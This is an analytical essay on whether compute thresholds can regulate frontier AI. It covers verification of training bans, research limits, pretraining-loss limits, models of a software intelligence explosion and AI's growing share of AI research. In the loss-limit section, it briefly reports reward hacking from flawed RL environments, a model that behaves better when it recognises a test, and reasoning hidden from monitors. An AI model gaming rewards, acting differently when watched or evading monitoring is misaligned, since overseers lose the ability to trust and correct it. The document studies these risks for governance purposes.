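Each lower threshold also covers more developers. At 10^24 FLOP, it could cover many companies that don't work on frontier models. A disclosure law can exempt those with low revenue, but a ban can't, because by then some of them could train the dangerous model.

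A lower limit also requires inspectors to look at smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that training done openly would happen in a few large data centers, while violations of a ban would be covert and might involve several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each. They describe ways to check a site without seeing everything its owner does. In *compute accounting*, a data center records what its chips do, and inspectors verify the record, partly by rerunning some of the jobs. The site passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

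Detecting a dangerous training run gets harder as the compute it needs falls. Suppose a site with 29,000 H100s can account for 99% of its chip-hours over 100 days. The remaining 1% is enough for 10^24 FLOP. That is too little to matter if a dangerous run takes 10^26 FLOP, but it is enough for the whole run if it takes 10^24.

Another method limits how much data can flow into and out of a group of 128 chips. The chips can still run a model that answers questions in text, but they can't usefully take part in a larger training run. However, they could do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year by themselves, so the method fails once a dangerous model can be trained with that much compute or less.

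Most of these methods need years of development. Rerunning jobs requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They still think verification is feasible if governments want it enough, since physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Barnett compares this to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But START inspectors faced nothing like the tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a given AI capability.

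Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from cloud companies, so that most chips stay in large data centers. That seems worth doing early, because collecting chips that people already own is much harder. But it doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, a gap that would matter once a single card could train a dangerous model.

### Restricting the research

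Limits on research would slow the decline in compute costs, while the other options are ways of keeping up with it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could keep track of the relevant researchers and regularly interview them about their work. This is more feasible than it sounds because few people can advance the frontier.

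But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state can't easily prove that it has no secret program. It might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its classified laboratories even if nobody there works on AI. If AI systems could do the research, interviewing people would be much less useful.

It's also unclear which research to restrict. Barnett wants narrow limits on work that increases general capabilities. But in Patel and Han's small experiments, better training text contributed more than better model designs. A ban on publishing new network designs would not affect progress from better text, which people collect and clean for many harmless reasons.

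Governments or companies could instead limit how much compute goes into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log how it uses its chips and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, with 51% then going to serving customers. A cap on research compute would still affect a developer that stays under a single-run threshold by keeping every run below 10^26 FLOP.

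Dean and Larsen admit their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The cap also requires someone to decide which projects count as capabilities research, and it applies only to companies whose chips the auditors can inspect.

### Regulating the model or the company

A trigger based on capability wouldn't depend on compute. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the rules would apply whether training it took 10^26 FLOP or 10^22. But the test comes after some or all of the training, when the weights already exist and somebody may have copied them. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that nobody has a good way to translate a score into a level of risk.

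Capability tests are therefore more useful for deciding about release than for preventing training. They also depend on developers submitting their models. The EU combines a presumption based on training compute with the power to designate other models. This gives the regulator some flexibility but doesn't help it find models it doesn't already know about.

Several American bills set thresholds in dollars. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It applies to organizations that spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. In October 2026, $5 million rents enough H100s for about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A dollar limit on one model goes out of date faster than a limit in FLOP because chips get cheaper while methods improve.

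The $100 million test should remain more effective for leading developers, because they need chips to run experiments and serve customers even when their training runs are small. It would probably cover the kind of company Kaplan describes, but it exempts the small groups that cheaper training allows to enter the field. Reason Foundation instead objects that if every state writes its own definition, developers will face a dozen different sets of rules.

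For disclosure laws, combining a company-size test with a lower compute threshold looks like the best of these options. It covers the developers that will probably reach new capabilities first, but it offers little protection against a later developer that wants to avoid attention.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and stop at each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, developers can reach a much lower perplexity without crossing a compute threshold, but a perplexity limit still stops them at the same point as before. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the acceleration seems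 to come from efficiency.

Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of OpenAI's released models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. If loss keeps falling at that rate from 0.732, OpenAI will reach 0.70 two and a half months after November and 0.68 after four, which leaves little time to negotiate the first limit.

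Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

His second objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. Developers can make technical choices that worsen the measured loss without harming the finished model, and they give up almost nothing by doing so because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be fairly easy. He also wants an adjustment for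 the different ways companies split text into tokens, which OpenAI employees said would not be difficult.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he cites automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. In order of increasing pretraining strength, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where a lower score means less misaligned behavior.

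Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better during tests. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

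A loss limit also leaves research free to continue. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's point that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train models. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, worries that if China steals that progress, the pause will probably end suddenly. He would rather cap compute for research or delay the use of new models. This may be the most serious objection as far as the compute barrier is concerned, because every improvement found during the pause reduces the compute needed to train the next model, including for people who never agreed to the limit.

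Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test internal models, and companies would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. This is a better plan for Anthropic and OpenAI than a limit on compute or loss alone, but it depends on access to the model. A government can count chips without a developer's cooperation, but to learn a model's loss it has to ask the developer or test the model itself.

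## Whether AI-driven research would speed up the decline

The rates of 3×, 10× and 60× a year come from a period when people did nearly all of the research. If AI systems take over that work, they may find better methods much faster. The compute needed for a dangerous capability would then fall faster than in any column of the projection, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the usual form of the argument. If AI systems could do everything human AI researchers do at a computer, and they found a more efficient algorithm, the same chips could run more of these systems, or smarter ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. If progress keeps getting faster this way while the hardware stays the same, they call it a *software intelligence explosion*.

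The workforce would be large from the start, because running a model takes much less compute than training it. According to Eth and Davidson, the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words per second. Similarly, the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example could run about 450,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights if they generated text as efficiently as they train models.

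A copy might not do as much work as one researcher, though. The first systems able to do the whole job might have to reason for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

### More researchers, harder problems

Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson use an example to show how these two effects compete. In it, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers.

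Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. Doublings get faster only if the factor is below two, the point at which the work and the workforce grow equally fast.

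The growth model used for the projection gives the same result in general form:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E

A is still the accumulated efficiency gain, but E now stands for research effort in general, not just experiment compute. Let R be the total research effort so far, so that E = dR/dt. Dividing the equation by E gives dA/dR = c × A^(1−β). If we ignore the starting values, this means A grows in proportion to R^(1/β).

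The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times efficiency, A, doubles each time cumulative research effort, R, doubles. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so r = 1/β.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. E is then k × A for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt) / A = c × k × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, or 1.35 times as long for r = 0.7 and 0.63 times as long for r = 3.

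Eth and Davidson calculate both cases, starting from a doubling time of one month:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |
| All five | About 300 days | About 150 days | About 74 days |

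If five doublings made training 32 times as efficient, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^24. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the same reduction would take about 18 months, so even a loop that fades could outpace today's progress for most of a year. That conclusion depends heavily on the one-month starting point, which Eth and Davidson chose mainly for illustration.

With r = 3, the model predicts infinite efficiency after about 82 days. In reality, r would have to fall as the methods approached the maximum efficiency physically possible on the chips, and nobody knows how far away that is.

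### Retraining inside the loop

The model treats improvement as continuous, but a new pretraining method only produces a better researcher after someone trains an AI system with it, so these improvements come in rounds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter, however large the improvements become.

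In the r = 3 column, the fifth doubling takes 4.8 days, far less than a 100-day training run. Better methods can shorten the run, and after four doublings of training efficiency the same 29,000 chips could retrain a model of the original ability in about six days. But if the developer uses the whole gain to save time, the new model will be no better at research than the original.

Eth and Davidson think developers could speed up training runs enough to keep the loop going. Some improvements, such as further post-training or better tools for an existing model, also don't need a new pretraining run. So the need to retrain would probably slow the loop most at the beginning, when each full run still takes months.

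### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems do all the research, by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast human research effort has grown:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of cumulative research effort

The value r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, which equals the doubling time of research effort divided by that of efficiency. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate for r was 1.4. With efficiency doubling every nine months, that corresponds to research effort doubling about every 13 months.

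Eth and Davidson collected this and other estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for optimization problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last row is especially rough. The median type of algorithm improved 28% a year on large problems, and Eth and Davidson divide this by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, roughly 7% a year. Image recognition is the most relevant row, since these chess programs and logic solvers don't use neural networks. For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary, unpublished analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested an r at least as high as for images.

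They then argue that the true r is higher, perhaps by a factor of two for post-training and similar gains, and another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This estimate is less secure than it looks because the first factor is based partly on Anthropic's unexplained figure of 3× a year for post-training.

Another weakness is that most of these estimates measure training efficiency. The number of AI researchers a set of chips can run depends instead on the compute needed to run each one. Suppose a new method lets a model one tenth the size, trained on one tenth the text, match the old one. Training then takes a hundredth of the compute, but the same chips can run only ten times as many copies. If every gain worked like this, an r of 1.4 for training would be an r of 0.7 for running, which is below the threshold.

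Eth and Davidson answer that the two kinds of efficiency have grown at similar rates. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Some methods also reduce the compute needed to run a model but not the compute needed to train it, and a developer can use training gains to make each AI researcher smarter instead of running more of them. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured how much more research a given gain in capability produces.

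The estimates also attribute all of the progress to researchers, although computing power grew over the same years. Some of the added computing power went into experiments, which a fixed set of chips would limit, and some went into increasingly large training runs, which affects how efficiency should be measured.

### A faster rate and a higher r

Estimates of r for language models usually start from the rate of 3× a year in the 2024 study of text prediction. Anson Ho, a co-author of that study, now prefers 10× a year. He writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that this change should raise estimates of r several-fold, which by itself makes an explosion much more likely.

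The formula gives a somewhat smaller increase. Since r depends on growth rates, going from 3× to 10× multiplies it by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. That figure also holds only if research effort grew no faster than people thought. Ho suspects that progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training, and if research effort sped up as well, r would rise by less.

Doubling Eth and Davidson's whole range of 1 to 4 would also be a mistake. Both that range and Ho's 10× include post-training, so doubling would count post-training gains twice.

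### Testing new methods at the old scale

Scale-dependent improvements, by contrast, would make r lower than past estimates. Suppose a method saves 1.1× when researchers discover it, and 4× after training runs have grown a thousandfold. An estimate made after that growth would include the full 4× as a gain from research. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stay roughly constant, so the same discovery would save only 1.1×.

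Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, tries to work out how much this matters. He uses invented numbers for a company that measures its own progress:

1. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would need 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3×.
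3. To see what the new methods are worth without extra compute, it also tests them with only 10^25 FLOP. The resulting model is weaker than the full 2026 model.
4. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this weaker model. The gain at constant compute is therefore 2.5×.

Davidson concludes that scale dependence counts against an explosion, but probably not by much. He thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for larger training runs to inflate the result much. At Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year, training compute grows about 1.5× in three months.

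The change from 3× to 2.5× lowers r more than it appears to, because the 3× is rounded down from 3.3×. The ratio ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 is about 0.76, so an r of 1.4 would drop to about 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The result also depends on how strongly a typical year's new methods favor large runs. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers, 0.067 and 0.093, tripling compute multiplies the gain by 1.5. The company's 3.3× would then shrink to 2.2× at the old scale, and an r of 1.4 would become 0.9. Most years don't produce anything like the transformer, so Davidson's smaller correction seems more realistic for recent progress. Companies could settle this by publishing the comparison in steps 3 and 4, as he asks.

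### Why Ho is more skeptical

After weighing the same two corrections, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, most of the efficiency gain since LSTMs came from running a couple of discoveries at larger and larger scale. In existing models of the feedback loop, that gain comes from research effort, or from a mix of research effort and experiment compute. As far as Ho knows, none includes larger training runs as a source of efficiency gains.

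AI researchers could get around this by finding methods that help a lot at today's scale, or many that each help a little. Ho thinks that is probably hard, since people would otherwise have found more of them already, but he admits that a data center full of geniuses might succeed where people haven't. Better data might also avoid the problem, and he thinks improving the tasks used for reinforcement learning might be enough for an explosion.

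Davidson and Ho disagree partly because they are looking at different measurements. Davidson asks about the gains that companies measure internally over short periods. Ho is thinking mostly of published estimates, some of which need a larger correction because they compare methods across many years and a huge increase in compute. Davidson's argument is stronger if companies' internal figures show gains of 10× a year over short intervals, but he says himself that this is so far a rumor.

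Ho expects AI research to speed up once AI systems do it, and gives about a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. Over such a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from, for example, 10^26 FLOP to 10^21, which a single H100 can do in about a month.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces the single parameter r with two conditions. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. More capable models can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient ones get more research out of each unit of compute on the tasks they already do. Neither kind of improvement can make up for the other, so even if AI systems did 90% of the tasks with very little compute, people would still have to do the remaining 10%.

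Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other source.

### How much research AI already does

Every model of the full loop assumes that AI systems have taken over the research, and by late 2026 they had taken over some of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular measure of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

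To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal documents, Slack messages and other work records, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises.

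The increase since February is so large that some of it is almost certainly real, even though Claude was rating its own role. But the measure doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time and the 26% may not be 26% of the hours.

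In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates the gain in engineering speed from AI at 1.4× at the start of 2026 and later at about 1.6× for OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's own researchers gave much higher estimates, with a median of 2× for Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 4× for the more capable Claude Mythos. Todd trusts these estimates less because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

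Making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Todd estimates that a 1.6× gain in researchers' productivity makes AI progress about 1.2× faster. Even if the 4× figure for productivity is right, Anthropic expects less than a 2× increase in the rate of progress. These estimates are roughly consistent. If progress rises as productivity to the power 0.4, a 1.6× productivity gain makes progress 1.2× faster and a 4× gain makes it 1.7× faster.

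If progress were 1.2 times as fast, a fall of 3× a year in compute requirements would become 3.7×, and 10× would become 16×. A hundredfold fall would take 20 months at 16× a year, instead of 24 at 10×. If progress doubled in speed, 10× a year would become 100×, and the same fall would take one year.

AI systems are also much better at some parts of research than at others. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Progress remained fast on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically,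 such as programming. A feedback loop would also need good judgment about which experiments are worth running.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. In his comparison, time horizons extrapolated from capability scores at an 80% success rate are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. A gap isn't surprising, because internal projects are messier than benchmark tasks, but those projects are also closer to the work AI would have to do for the feedback argument to hold.

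### OpenAI's loss since February

The sharpest sign of acceleration in 2026 is OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The curve might look like this if AI systems had suddenly become useful for pretraining research.

It might look the same for a more ordinary reason. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break comes around the time a model code-named Spud arrived, in about March. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research at once, and then used its spare compute for several larger runs in a row. The timing is at least possible,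 since Spud and GPT-6.2 are about five or six months apart and the largest runs usually take three or four months.

gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat. That seems right. The slow improvement before February is as unusual as the fast improvement after it, and a backlog of research explains both.

The capability scores didn't show a matching break. One possible reason is that loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another, which METR suggested in a research note on December 5. Models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. If the newer models gain less from long reasoning than some of their predecessors did, their better pretraining would only partly show up in test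 scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research reports.

Under either explanation, the sevenfold change in slope doesn't mean that algorithms improved seven times faster, since larger runs also lower the loss.

### Two changes of speed, or one that came twice

Capability scores have also been rising faster, but the clearest change came in 2024, before AI systems could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. Three of four measures showed a clear acceleration. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed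 no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved on the ECI at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Steady exponential growth in effective compute should produce a straight line on this index, because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. A feedback loop with r above 1 should eventually bend the line upward. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, but one model isn't enough evidence that the line has bent.

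Anthropic's internal index is further reason to suspect a second acceleration. METR, which had access to unpublished results, found that scores had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

Mythos gained about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, and its unusual size could explain some of that. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. Writing soon after its release, Todd thought the most likely causes of the jump were chance and a big increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat at the same rate. He also considered a faster payoff from general skills in carrying out long tasks, and an early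 feedback loop, but thought researchers' productivity hadn't risen enough to support the feedback loop explanation.

METR argues that a one-time jump isn't enough to explain its data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump with Mythos plus a moderate change in slope also fits well. In that version, progress after Mythos is 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's internal use of Mythos contributed to the faster slope, though it should take some time for a better research assistant to lead to better models.

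A later addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, gives an explanation that needs no feedback loop. OpenAI's models accounted for most of the 2024 acceleration in the ECI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole isn't improving four times as fast as before 2024.

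This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's preferred one, and it doesn't require AI assistance to be more useful than Greenblatt and Todd estimate. Both causes could be at work, since a company can adopt a better training method while its researchers get better tools. If Anthropic was only catching up with an existing method, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line until the gains from that method run out. If AI research is feeding back on itself with r above 1, the line should keep getting steeper. There is only about a year of scores since the break, which is too little to show which is happening.

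## How much compute the research itself needs

AI systems may soon supply most of the labor for AI research, but testing their ideas will still require chips. *Experiment compute* is computation used to test ideas, not for the final training run. Estimates of the cost of retraining usually exclude it. A training run of 10^24 FLOP may cost only $2 million because another developer has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars finding an efficient method.

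*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's chips also exchanged data more slowly than Meta's. But the 2.8 million hours don't include the experiments that led to the method.

### How developers divide their compute

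*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the final runs of their released models.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on R&D | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

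The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from documents the two Chinese companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP for each released model and converted them into dollars, assuming a range of chip prices and utilization rates. The result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

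OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years and so counted $2 billion for research.

The other 77% to 90% paid for experiments, synthetic training text, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending rather than FLOP, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If final runs used 40% of the chips' rated speed and everything else used 20%, a 10% share of spending would be an 18% share of the FLOP, which is still the smaller part.

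### Why small tests aren't enough

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). Testing every idea only on a tiny model would therefore save a lot of compute, but it could mislead a developer about which ideas work in large models.

Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, which rarely ran short of memory, and its value became clear only when models grew. Teaching GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time too, though the same training works very well on larger models.

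Developers retest promising ideas at larger and larger sizes. OpenAI had "a number of very large de-risking runs" for GPT-4.5, according to its video about the model, as quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A trial with 1% of that compute would occupy 360 to 1,650 H100s for 100 days.

Josephson thinks methods whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains. That number is hard to defend because it comes from a reading of the literature, and his team's own experiments used a model with only 165 million weights.

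### What happens when only labor grows

Suppose AI systems increase the amount of research labor a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. The resulting speedup in research depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer will want σ% more compute per researcher. A high σ means careful thought can replace many experiments. At a σ of zero, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks.

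Economists usually write this as

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labor and γ sets how much weight compute gets. Let K and L both start at 1, with equal weights (γ = 0.5), and then raise L to 100:

- With close substitutes (σ = 2.58, so ρ = 0.612), 100^0.612 is 16.8, and F = (0.5 + 8.4)^1.63, or about 35.
- With strong complements (σ = 0.1, so ρ = −9), 100^(−9) is practically zero, and F = 0.5^(−1/9), or about 1.08.

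The first developer does research 35 times as fast, and the second only 8% faster. If the compute needed for a capability had been falling 10× a year, the next tenfold fall would take about 10 days in the first case and 11 months in the second. (This assumes that progress is proportional to research effort and that ideas don't get harder to find along the way.)

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
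|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× | None |
| 1 | 10× | None |
| 0.89 | 7× | 325× |
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 5× |
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× |

When σ is below 1, the gain from adding labor always has a limit, but the limit can be so high that it hardly matters at first. At σ = 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labor still gives almost three quarters of the gain it would give at σ = 1.

### Opposite answers from the same data

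Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices. Chips got much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, their response to the price change reveals σ.

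In the first version of the model, the inputs are labor and raw compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58). Labor and compute therefore look like close substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed set of chips if the returns to research are high enough.

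The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. If the largest run grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, an experiment that uses 1% as much compute also needs ten times as many FLOP. Training runs grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements, so more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

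In the second case, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, to the point that even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. They consider this fairly implausible.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's research used a third as much compute as training its models did, every year. They took that ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that research uses several times as much compute as the final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong one wouldn't affect the estimates, because the regression would absorb the error. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because assuming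 a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The first estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of compute. A different calculation lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labor and compute mild complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but the change moves σ from above the threshold in their model to below it. The second estimate stays close to zero in most of their checks.

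### Algorithms that have to wait for compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call those findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are both among the colleagues. They suggest that it may be enough to measure how much research effort rises when AI models improve, without working out exactly how labor and compute combine. Progress then accelerates by itself if

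return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

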